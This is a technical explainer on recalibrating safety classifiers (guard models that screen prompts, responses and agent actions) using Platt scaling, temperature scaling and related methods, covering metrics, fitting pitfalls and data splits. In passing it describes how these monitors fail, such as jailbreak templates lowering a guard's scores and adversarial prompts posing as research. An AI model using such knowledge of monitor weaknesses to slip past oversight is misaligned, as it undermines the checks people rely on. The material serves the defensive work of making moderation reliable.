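# Recalibrating safety classifiers with Platt and temperature scaling: when it works and what it cannot fix

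## What a safety classifier's score means and when it is calibrated

A safety classifier, or guard model, predicts whether a prompt, a response or an AI agent's action is harmful under a stated policy. The score it gives each prediction is often more extreme than its accuracy warrants. Platt scaling and temperature scaling correct such scores after training by fitting one or two parameters on labelled examples, which can bring the predicted probabilities close to observed frequencies. Neither method improves how well the classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones, or turns a score for "harmful or harmless" into a measure of something else, such as whether a person should review the item.

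### From a verdict token to a probability

Meta's Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are typical current guards. Each is a language model further trained on examples labelled under a safety policy. An operator can run it on the user's prompt before the main model answers, on the answer before the user sees it, or on both. The guard reads the conversation and produces its verdict as the next token (a word or part of a word). The verdict is "safe" or "unsafe", "yes" or "no", or "harmful" or "unharmful", depending on the guard. Many guards also name a category of harm. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) audited nine guards using only the two-way verdict, because their lists of categories differ too much to compare.

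A guard of this kind does not print a probability of harm. Before it settles on a token, it computes a raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. To get a probability of harm, Liu and colleagues keep only the logits of the two verdict tokens and renormalise over the pair. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe":

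p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(u) gives p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − s))). The function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. So p depends only on the difference between the two logits. *PSRT* (2025) uses this fact in a proof about guards that reason before they answer. The difference, z = u − s, is the guard's score on the log-odds scale, and it is the logit that matters for a two-way verdict. At z = 0, p is 0.5. If u is 12 and s is 9, then z is 3 and p is 0.953. Doubling z to 6 raises p only to 0.998, because p changes little with z near the ends of the probability scale.

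Renormalising over the two verdict tokens discards how much probability the model gave them in total. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.015 over the whole vocabulary, "safe" has 0.005, and the other 98% is on tokens that aren't verdicts. The renormalised score is still p = 0.75. As a control, *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) stores the full-vocabulary probabilities alongside the renormalised ones. It also confirms that each verdict label is a single token in every model tested. When a verdict spans several tokens, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) multiplies the token probabilities within each verdict, then normalises across the verdicts. For example, if a model splits "unsafe" into "un" with probability 0.60 and "safe" with probability 0.95, the product is 0.57. If plain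 "safe" has probability 0.30, then p = 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.30) = 0.66.

Some guards compute their score differently. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built in *Safety Reconstructed*, estimates how likely the text itself is under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe". The difference between the two log-likelihoods serves as the logit, and its sigmoid is a probability of harm if both labels are assumed to be equally common. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) trains its guard on a label for every token of a response, safe until the harm begins and unsafe from there on. Calibrating such a guard requires first choosing one number to represent the whole response. Some models expose no usable number. When Hu (2026) tested thirteen models as moderators in *Safety-Flag*, the interface to gpt-5.4-mini hid the token probabilities, so only the verdict and the confidence the model stated in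 words were available.

The renormalised score is available with the verdict without extra computation and lies between 0 and 1, so people use it in other systems. *ThinkSafe* (2026), for example, uses a guard's probability of "safe" as a reward in training another model. But the softmax only guarantees that the two numbers are positive and add up to one. One has to check against labels whether 95 in a hundred items that score 0.95 are harmful.

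### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier's probabilities of harm are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 30% of all items given p = 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for every other value. Because calibration describes groups of items, a single harmless item at p = 0.9 doesn't show that the classifier is miscalibrated.

Weather forecasters studied calibration long before safety classifiers existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins by stated probability. In the 40 to 49% bin, it rained after 8 of 15 forecasts, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little low. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the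 diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as a single number. It is the average absolute difference between each bin's mean predicted probability and its observed frequency, weighted by the bin's share of all items. Suppose a guard gives 800 verdicts with confidence 0.98, of which 90% are right, and 200 with confidence 0.70, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.074.

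ECE = 0.8 × |0.98 − 0.90| + 0.2 × |0.70 − 0.65| = 0.064 + 0.010 = 0.074

Stated confidence is off by 7.4 percentage points on average. Both bins are overconfident, and Liu and colleagues also found overconfidence in most of the guards they audited. The ECE would be the same if the second bin were underconfident by the same amount.

Two other measures, the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL), need no bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. NLL is the average, over all items, of −ln p if the item is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. Lower is better for both. NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, because its penalty for a single item has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty can't exceed 1. For example, a harmful item at p = 0.2 adds 0.64 to the Brier sum and 1.6 to the NLL sum, but at p = 0.01 it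 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the NLL sum.

### Confidence in the verdict and probability of harm

The ECE above compared accuracy with verdict confidence, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. A guard that puts p at 0.2, for example, calls the item safe with confidence 0.8. Hu measures calibration on this quantity, so his reliability diagrams begin at 0.5, the lowest confidence the favoured of two verdicts can have. Other work, such as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), compares p itself with the share of positive items. Both measures are called ECE, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same guard.

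Consider a guard that has confidence 0.8 in every verdict and hands out "harmful" and "safe" equally often.

| Verdict | Items | Verdict confidence | Verdicts that are right | p | Items that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "harmful" | 5,000 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.8 | 90% |
| "safe" | 5,000 | 0.8 | 70% | 0.2 | 30% |

Of the 10,000 verdicts, 8,000 are right, so accuracy is 0.8. Confidence is also 0.8, which makes the ECE on verdict confidence zero. Yet p is off by 0.1 for every item. For example, items with p = 0.2 are harmful 30% of the time.

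An operator who trusts p and automatically allows the "safe" half expects 1,000 harmful items in it, but there are 1,500. This gap doesn't show in the pooled figure because the "harmful" verdicts are more accurate than p implies by the same amount as the "safe" verdicts are less accurate. A user whose harmless request is blocked may well complain, but nobody looks at an item that was let through unless the operator samples and labels allowed traffic.

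Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, illustrate the general argument with a patient who is told that he has disease D with probability 0.6 and that the score is confidence-calibrated. He wants to know about D, but he can conclude only that the diagnosis is right for 60% of the patients who are told they have a disease with probability 0.6, whichever disease it is. In their constructed example, a predictor whose confidence is always 0.6 is right 20% of the time about one disease and always right about another. Its ECE is zero when all predictions are pooled and 0.4 when the predictions for each disease are pooled separately. A real image classifier showed a milder form of the problem. Among its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched the average confidence of 0.545, but predictions of one class were right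 about 20% of the time and predictions of another about 90%.

Their remedy is to check calibration separately for each predicted label, which is equivalent to checking p when there are two labels. Confidence calibration pooled over both verdicts is not equivalent to the stronger notions, even with only two classes, and the guard in the table is a counterexample. Silva Filho and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that it is equivalent whenever there are two classes, because their formula, as written, pools confidence over both verdicts.

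Some guard policies use the classifier's confidence to decide which prompts to review. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla prompts that refuses a prompt when its probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Of the remaining prompts, it sends those whose most likely class has a probability of 0.55 or less to review and allows the rest. A prompt can therefore skip review because the classifier is confident in its top class. The figure to check is the share of allowed prompts that are harmful, which pooled accuracy at a given confidence doesn't measure. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) makes a similar point about safety-critical uses in general, where the right action can depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. Automatically allowing a harmful prompt is one such outcome.

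### Error rates, prevalence and ranking

The threshold an operator picks on p determines the guard's miss rate, which is the share of harmful items that get through, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags or blocks. In Hu's results, the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B, used as a moderator, missed 8% of harmful items but flagged 85% of harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones. It also had the lowest ECE, 0.127, of the five models in Hu's main ranking, so an operator choosing among them by calibration error alone would have picked it despite its high miss rate.

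The miss rate and false-alarm rate alone don't determine what share of flagged items are harmful. That also depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. For example, a guard might have a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If half the traffic is harmful, 95% of the items it flags are harmful, but if only 1% of the traffic is harmful, 15% are. A calibrated p therefore reflects the prevalence in a particular stream of items.

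Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Since only the order of the scores matters, dividing every logit by ten changes nearly every p but leaves AUROC the same. Lek and colleagues report a related measure, AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. That curve plots the share of flagged items that are harmful (precision) against the share of harmful items that are flagged (recall) as the threshold changes.

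A classifier can rank items well but be poorly calibrated, or rank them poorly but be well calibrated. Lek and colleagues found an example of each on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the best AUPRC of all the guards they tested, 90.5 out of 100, but an ECE of 0.117. ShieldGemma 27B, an older guard from Google, had an AUPRC of only 63.7 but an ECE of 0.042. A low ECE is easier to achieve than it looks. If 5% of traffic is harmful, a classifier that gives every item p = 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two items apart. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) describes such a classifier as calibrated "but of little use".

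Rescaling can repair only one of these two faults. Silva Filho and colleagues split the Brier score into a calibration loss, the distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and a refinement loss, which arises when harmful and harmless items receive the same score. The guard in the table has a Brier score of 0.16. Changing its two values of p to the true frequencies, from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.2 to 0.3, lowers the Brier score to 0.15. Adjusting the values further cannot lower it, because harmful and harmless items still share each value.

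## Fitting Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling and temperature scaling both rescale a guard's logit and pass the result through a sigmoid to get a new probability. For a guard with two verdicts, the main practical difference is that Platt scaling has a slope and an intercept, while temperature scaling has only a slope.

### Origins and formulas

*Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (Platt, 1999) presents a method designed for the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and gives each item a number whose sign indicates the predicted class. This number is not a probability. Platt left the machine's training unchanged and afterwards fitted a sigmoid that maps its outputs to probabilities.

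The same map works on the logit of a neural network. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the new probability as

p′ = σ(az + b)

where σ is the sigmoid, z is the logit, and a and b are the two numbers to fit. They then simplified the map. Their temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax. With two verdict tokens, this gives

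exp(u/T) / (exp(u/T) + exp(s/T)) = σ((u − s)/T) = σ(z/T)

so it is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes it away.

Suppose a guard gives a prompt log-odds of z = 6, so p = 0.998. Temperature scaling with T = 4 changes the log-odds to 6/4 = 1.5, so p′ = 0.818. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −2 changes them to 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1, so p′ = 0.731. Temperature scaling keeps the point where p′ = 0.5 at z = 0 for any T, but the intercept in this Platt map moves it to z = 4, where 0.5z − 2 = 0. A prompt at z = 3 therefore goes from p = 0.953 to p′ = 0.378 under the Platt map.

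Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of a temperature for calibration. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used the slope in 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities for a binary outcome was calibrated. His null hypothesis was a slope of 1. A slope below 1 meant that the probabilities varied too much (overconfidence), and a slope above 1 meant that they varied too little. A guard's fitted slope can be read the same way.

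Before Platt, Hastie and Tibshirani used a one-parameter sigmoid that fixed p = 0.5 at a score of zero. Temperature scaling uses the same curve but fits it differently. Platt knew of their sigmoid but objected that a single parameter may not be enough to model the true probability.

### Fitting the parameters

The operator runs the guard on the calibration set and records each item's logit z and label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The guard must not have been trained on these items, because a model's scores on its training data can be distributed differently from its scores on new data. In a support vector machine, for example, scores on training examples cluster at the edges of the margin. Platt therefore fit the sigmoid on 30% of the data held out from training, or used cross-validation.

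The next step is to find the a and b that minimise the negative log-likelihood. With m = az + b for each item, the NLL summed over the set is

L(a, b) = Σ [ln(1 + exp(m)) − ym]

For temperature scaling, m is z/T and the search is over T alone. Both problems are convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Lin, Lin and Weng prove this for Platt scaling in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, and Mattei and Loureiro prove it for temperature scaling when the loss is written in terms of 1/T. The search is also fast, and Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in ten iterations of a standard optimiser. The Python library scikit-learn now includes temperature scaling. Fitting doesn't change the guard's weights. The operator computes z for each new item and applies the fitted formula.

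Minimising NLL repairs a classifier even though its training probably minimised the same loss. Guo and colleagues give a likely explanation, based on an image network. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. In their experiment, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the NLL on those images got worse. A map with one or two parameters, fitted to fresh labels, has little room to overfit in this way.

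### Smoothed targets and numerical corrections

If some threshold separates every harmful item in the calibration set from every harmless one, the best a is infinite. A steeper sigmoid always fits such labels better, until every p′ is 0 or 1. Platt avoided this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With N₊ harmful and N₋ harmless items, they are

harmful: (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2)  harmless: 1 / (N₋ + 2)

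With 5 harmful and 95 harmless items, for example, the targets are 0.857 and 0.010. The fit minimises the same loss with these targets in place of y. Lin and colleagues show that the loss then has a finite minimum as long as the scores are not all equal. As the set grows, the targets approach 1 and 0 and the smoothing matters less.

Temperature scaling fails when every verdict in the calibration set is correct, because the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero. Mattei and Loureiro note that this could be the right result if the guard really never errs, but the more realistic cause is a calibration set that is too small. In that case, the fit would make an overconfident guard even more confident. They suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence, or adding a little smoothing.

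Platt also published pseudocode for his fit, and Lin and colleagues found several faults in it. When the code computes the loss for new parameters, it uses the last example's target for every example. Its optimisation method, Levenberg–Marquardt, is not guaranteed to reach the minimum. The exponentials can overflow, and the code has to treat log(0) as −200. Subtracting p from 1 also loses nearly all significant digits when p is close to 1. At m = 64, for example, double-precision arithmetic gives exactly zero.

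Their version uses Newton's method, with a check that shortens any step that doesn't lower the loss enough. It also rearranges the loss so that 1 − p never appears and picks whichever of two equivalent formulas has an exponential that can't overflow. In one line, with t for the target, the loss for an item is

max(m, 0) − tm + ln(1 + exp(−|m|))

Lin and colleagues compared the two programs on 110 fits for each of two data sets, after fixing the wrong-target bug in Platt's. On one data set the final losses were identical. On the other, Platt's code had an average of 589 overflow errors per fit and ended with an average loss of 158.62, against 157.83 for the new version. The average difference was small, but some fits failed to reach a decent solution. An operator can avoid these failures by using a maintained library. LIBSVM, a widely used support vector machine package, has included the corrected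 code since version 2.6.

### What each fit guarantees about the harm rate

At the minimum of L, the derivatives with respect to a and b are zero. The derivative of ln(1 + exp(m)) is σ(m), which is p′, so the conditions are

∂L/∂b = Σ (p′ − y) = 0
∂L/∂a = Σ z(p′ − y) = 0

In Platt scaling, the condition from b makes the average p′ on the calibration set equal the observed harm rate. With smoothed targets, the average p′ instead equals the average target, which differs slightly from the harm rate. In the set of 5 harmful and 95 harmless items, it is 5.3% instead of 5%. With 50 harmful and 950 harmless items, it is 5.004%. The condition from a means that the remaining errors have no linear trend with the score. Neither condition guarantees that p′ is right at every score, because errors in the middle of the range can still offset errors at the ends.

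Temperature scaling has no b, so only the condition with z remains, and the average p′ need not equal the harm rate. Mattei and Loureiro show that under this condition, the average NLL on the real labels equals the average NLL expected if the new probabilities were true. They also warn that changing the temperature can shift the predicted class proportions in unexpected ways, even though a higher T makes every prediction less certain. They describe another method, proposed by Clarté and colleagues, that chooses the T at which average confidence equals accuracy. This doesn't make the average p′ match the harm rate either, because accuracy counts both verdicts together.

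The missing intercept matters most when a guard's logits are consistently too high or too low. Suppose the guard's logit z is 2 higher than the true log-odds of harm on every item. An item at z = 1 then has a true probability of 0.27, but the guard gives it 0.73. Temperature scaling cannot lower this to 0.27, because dividing 1 by any positive T gives a positive number, and the sigmoid of a positive number is above 0.5.

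The table shows the results of fitting both methods to such a guard, using a large calibration set with equal numbers of items at four scores. The best temperature is about 2.16. Platt scaling with unsmoothed labels recovers a = 1 and b = −2.

| z | Original p | Share harmful | p′, temperature scaling | p′, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.386 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.614 | 0.269 |
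| 3 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.800 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.910 | 0.953 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.500 | 0.678 | 0.500 |

Temperature scaling improves the middle two rows but makes the lowest row worse. The items at z = −1 are harmful 5% of the time, but their predicted probability rises from 27% to 39% because any T above 1 moves probabilities toward 50%. An operator who used p′ to decide what to allow would overestimate the risk of these items even more than before.

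A very large fitted T can be a sign of this problem. Suppose every item in the set had z = 1 and 27% were harmful. The loss would keep falling as T grew, and every p′ would approach 0.5, the closest temperature scaling can get to 0.27.

People often recommend temperature scaling because it never changes a verdict, and so never lowers accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other map that is linear in the logits has this property. With two classes, this is because az + b has the same sign as z at every z only if b is zero and a is positive. The property is useful when a guard's boundary is right, but it also means that temperature scaling can't correct a guard that calls too many items harmful.

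### When a sigmoid is the right shape

Both methods assume that the true log-odds of harm are a linear function of z. This holds exactly if the scores of harmful items and the scores of harmless items each follow a normal distribution, with different means but the same variance. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) derives Platt scaling from this assumption.

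Let harmful items have mean score μ₁, harmless items mean μ₀, both with standard deviation s₀, and let π be the prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm at score z are the prior odds π/(1 − π) times the ratio of the two densities. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds = ln(π/(1 − π)) + [(z − μ₀)² − (z − μ₁)²] / (2s₀²)

The z² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line with

a = (μ₁ − μ₀) / s₀²
b = ln(π/(1 − π)) − (μ₁² − μ₀²) / (2s₀²)

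For example, suppose harmful items average 6, harmless items average −2, the standard deviation is 4 and 27% of items are harmful. Then a = 8/16 = 0.5 and b = −1 − 32/32 = −2, which gives the Platt map from the earlier example. Temperature scaling is right only if the two terms of b cancel. If the classes are equally common, the two means must be equally far from zero on opposite sides. A guard's operator has no particular reason to expect the terms to cancel, especially when harm is rare.

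If the variances differ, the z² terms don't cancel and the log-odds follow a parabola, so no straight line is exactly right even with normal scores. For example, if the means stay at 6 and −2 but the standard deviation is 2 for harmful items and 4 for harmless ones, the probability of harm peaks at z = 8.7. It falls for higher scores because the wider harmless distribution has more of its items at the far end. Platt rejected a two-variance model of this kind partly because its probabilities fell again as the score rose. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) analyses a case with two normal classes of different variance, and Mattei and Loureiro cite it as showing that the best map is generally nonlinear even in very simple settings.

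Normally distributed scores give a sigmoid, but other distributions can too. Platt saw that the scores of his support vector machines were far from normal and looked closer to exponential. Bayes' rule also gives a sigmoid for two exponential densities. This works whenever the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is a linear function of the score.

It is less clear how often real scores come close to this. Böken (2021), in *On the appropriateness of Platt scaling in classifier calibration*, examined when the method suits a classifier. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Platt scaling becomes well calibrated as the held-out set grows. The proof concerns classifiers whose logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, which are much simpler than a guard built on a language model. *Large-scale probabilistic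 predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) argues that the best curve is quite often far from a sigmoid. In that case, assuming a sigmoid does the most harm when data are plentiful, because a large set could have revealed the true shape.

Before choosing a method, an operator can sort the calibration set by z, divide it into groups, and plot ln(harmful/harmless) for each group against its average z. A straight line supports Platt scaling. If the line also passes through the origin, temperature scaling is enough.

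### Beta calibration, isotonic regression and the choice of map

If the line bends, a more flexible map may fit better. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, proposed one with three parameters. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains that it assumes a beta distribution for the scores in each class, which suits scores between 0 and 1. Applied to a guard's p, it gives

new log-odds = a₀ ln p − a₁ ln(1 − p) + c

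with a₀ and a₁ not negative. When the two slopes are equal, this is Platt scaling on the logit. When they differ, a₁ controls the confident "harmful" verdicts and a₀ the confident "safe" ones. With a₀ = 1, a₁ = 0.5 and c = 0, an item at z = 6 moves from 0.998 to 0.953, while an item at z = −6 stays at 0.002. Beta calibration can therefore soften overconfident "harmful" verdicts without touching "safe" ones. A temperature of 2 would also move the first item to 0.953, but it would raise the second to 0.047.

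Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises, and it fits a rising series of steps. The usual algorithm, which *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) calls pool-adjacent-violators, sorts the items by score and averages the labels of neighbours that are in the wrong order. If six items in rising order of score have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are in the wrong order, so both get 0.5 and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The last two items get p′ = 1 based on only two labels. This is how isotonic regression overfits small sets, a weakness that Kull and colleagues point out.

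Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression and several other methods on 19 model and data set pairs. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than isotonic regression on 16 of them. On a 100-class image task, for example, temperature scaling reduced one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling to many classes, raised the ECE to 25.5%. These results helped make temperature scaling popular, but they have little bearing on a guard. With 100 classes, matrix scaling fits more than 10,000 parameters, and Guo and colleagues attribute its failure to overfitting. With two classes, Platt scaling has only one more parameter than temperature scaling.

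Only one of the 19 pairs was a two-class task, which sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 6.63% to 1.84%, and isotonic regression, fitted on 872 held-out reviews, cut it to 1.65%. Matrix scaling, which includes an intercept, also reached 1.84%, so the intercept evidently did not improve ECE on this task. However, this ECE pools confidence over both verdicts, so it could miss a bias towards one of them.

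| Map | Parameters | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Labels are very few, or the line is straight and passes through the origin |
| Platt scaling | 2 | The line is straight; the natural first choice for a two-verdict guard |
| Beta calibration | 3 | The slope for "harmful" verdicts differs from the slope for "safe" ones |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | The line bends in some other way, and labels are plentiful at every score |

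Platt scaling is the sensible default for a guard because it adds only one parameter to temperature scaling and can correct a constant bias, which temperature scaling cannot. If there is no bias, the fitted b will be close to zero and the two methods will give nearly the same probabilities.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to fit Platt scaling on probabilities instead of logits. Some published descriptions define the method that way. For example, *Credit scoring using neural networks and SURE posterior probability calibration* (2021) feeds a classifier's predicted probabilities into the logistic regression. The recalibrated probability is then σ(ap + b), where p is the predicted probability. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the result always lies between σ(b) and σ(a + b). With a = 8 and b = −4, that range is 0.018 to 0.982, so an operator who wants to automatically allow only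 items with a risk below 1% could not allow any.

Fitting Platt scaling on probabilities instead of logits can also damage a guard that was already calibrated. With logits, setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the scores unchanged, but no values of a and b do this with probabilities, because ap + b is linear in p and the log-odds of p are not. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) points out that the resulting calibration error remains however large the calibration set is.

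The remedy is to convert p back to the logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)) before fitting. Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling gives the same result from log-probabilities as from logits. If an interface returns log-probabilities for the two verdict tokens, their difference is exactly z, because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum.

Converting p back to z fails if p was stored with too little precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, p rounds to exactly 1 once z passes about 6.2, and in the 32-bit format once z passes about 17. The log-odds of 1 are infinite, so people often cap p at a value such as 0.999, which corresponds to z = 6.9. Items whose real scores were 7 and 25 then enter the fit with the same z, and the map must give them the same p′. If nearly all the items above the cap are harmful, they also make the slope too steep for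 the items below it. Computing z from the two logits before the softmax avoids the problem. However, some interfaces return only the few most probable tokens, and if the less probable verdict isn't among them, the operator can only put a lower bound on the absolute value of z.

A negative fitted slope means that items with higher scores were less often harmful in the calibration set. The usual causes are reversed labels, swapped verdict tokens or a very small calibration set. The operator should find the cause before using the map, because a negative slope reverses the guard's ranking. Temperature scaling can't produce a negative slope because T must be positive. The same fault instead makes the fitted T grow without limit.

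Platt's notation can cause a similar error. He wrote the sigmoid as 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)), where f is the score, so his A and B have the opposite signs to a and b. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* therefore requires A to be negative. Lin and colleagues also follow Platt's convention. A program that does so would report A = −0.5 and B = 2 for the map with a = 0.5 and b = −2. If the operator puts those numbers into σ(az + b) without flipping their signs, a prompt at z = 6 gets a probability of 0.269 instead of 0.731.

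## Choosing and labelling the held-out data

The fitted a and b depend on which items the operator labels and how accurately. The calibration set should contain items that the guard was not trained on and that are typical of the traffic it will classify, including traffic it lets through.

### Why the guard's training data will not do

A guard is usually more accurate on its training examples than on new ones, so a map fitted on those examples tends to overstate the guard's confidence on new items. Suppose a guard gives every item a logit of 6 or −6, and 99.5% of its verdicts are right on its training data but only 90% on new traffic. The best temperature is 1.13 for the training data and 2.73 for the new traffic. With T = 1.13, the guard's confidence on new traffic would be 99.5%, even though one verdict in ten is wrong.

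Public benchmarks can have the same problem, because the guard's developer may have trained on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public datasets but on only 33.8% of 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study. Training on the public prompts may explain the gap, but the new prompts also used different tactics, such as posing as corporate or academic research, and 135 of them called for a refusal, so harder attacks may account for much of it. Either way, a map fitted on the public prompts would be far too confident on the new ones.

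Developers can search for such overlap. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guard for the individual steps of AI agents, compares each test instruction with its nearest neighbour in the training data. The similarity was below 0.90 for at least 99.7% of the test instructions. An operator who downloads a guard usually can't run this search, so recent traffic labelled under the operator's own policy is a safer source of held-out data. Researchers often lack that option. Liu and colleagues fitted every temperature on one small benchmark, XSTest, because some of their other datasets had no validation set.

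### Separate sets for the map, the thresholds and the final test

The operator should divide the labelled items into three sets before fitting anything. The operator uses the calibration set to fit a and b and to choose between Platt scaling and a more flexible map. The operator then uses the threshold set to choose the values of p′ at which to allow or block, and the test set to measure the error rates of the finished policy. If the operator changes a threshold after seeing the test results, the test items become part of the threshold set and the policy needs a new test set.

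Thresholds need their own data because, when many are tried, the most permissive one that meets a target on one set of items has probably met it partly by chance. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, recalibrated Laya, a model that chooses from a list of options, such as ticket categories, and gives each option a probability. They picked a threshold at which at most 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, then applied it to items they had held back. The error on those items averaged 10.5% and exceeded 10% in all ten random divisions of the data.

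In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) used separate data for each stage of a study of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. They chose the wording of their prompts on a development split. They used 2,000 items to fit the detectors' temperatures and choose the ranges in which to allow, escalate or block, and another 1,000 to calibrate the model that reviewed escalated items. Then they froze everything and tested on 47,611 items. Fitting a temperature and choosing thresholds on the same 2,000 items does little harm, because one parameter can hardly overfit 2,000 labels. Isotonic regression can overfit them, so the thresholds need to be chosen on separate data.

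When there are too few labels for separate fitting and checking sets, the operator can use the same items for both through cross-fitting. The operator splits the items into five folds, fits the map on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until every item has a probability from a map fitted without its label. The operator can use these probabilities to compare maps and choose thresholds, then fits the final map on all five folds. A separate test set is still necessary, because the operator has used every label to choose the map and thresholds.

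Khan and Misri measured how much cross-fitting matters. They sorted 1,065 questions into four groups by type and number of options and averaged the ECE over the groups. Isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.000 when fitted and scored on the same items, but 0.108 with cross-fitting. Cross-fitting raised the ECE of Platt scaling from 0.035 to 0.078. With one temperature per group, the ECE was 0.074 without cross-fitting and 0.073 with it, so there was almost nothing to correct when only a single parameter was fitted to each group. Results from any one division of the items for cross-fitting were noisy, partly because the smallest group had only 25 items. Averaged over ten divisions, the ECE was 0.046 for Platt scaling and 0.074 for isotonic regression.

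### Keeping related items in the same set

One jailbreak template can carry hundreds of requests, and if its wording lowers the guard's logit by 3, it probably does so in most of the copies. A random split puts copies in both the calibration set and the test set. The calibration map then corrects for that template and scores better on the test set, but neither the correction nor the score applies to new templates. The operator should therefore keep all copies of a template in the same set, and likewise all turns of a conversation, which share a subject and often a label.

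Random splits made recalibration look better than it was in Khan and Misri's data. The average ECE was 0.143 before recalibration and fell to 0.073 with random folds. When they fitted the temperatures on six of their seven datasets and tested on the remaining one, the average fell only to 0.099, and ECE rose on two of the seven datasets. They repeated the comparison on 33 versions of the model, and recalibration helped 31 of them with random folds but only 21 with a whole dataset held out.

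Removing exact duplicates can still leave near-duplicates in different splits. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied guards that read a language model's internal activations. They found eight pairs of prompts across different splits that differed only in capital letters or spacing. In the second phase, they kept each cluster of near-duplicate prompts in one split. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) removes duplicates across datasets as well as within them, and keeps nine whole datasets out of training and validation.

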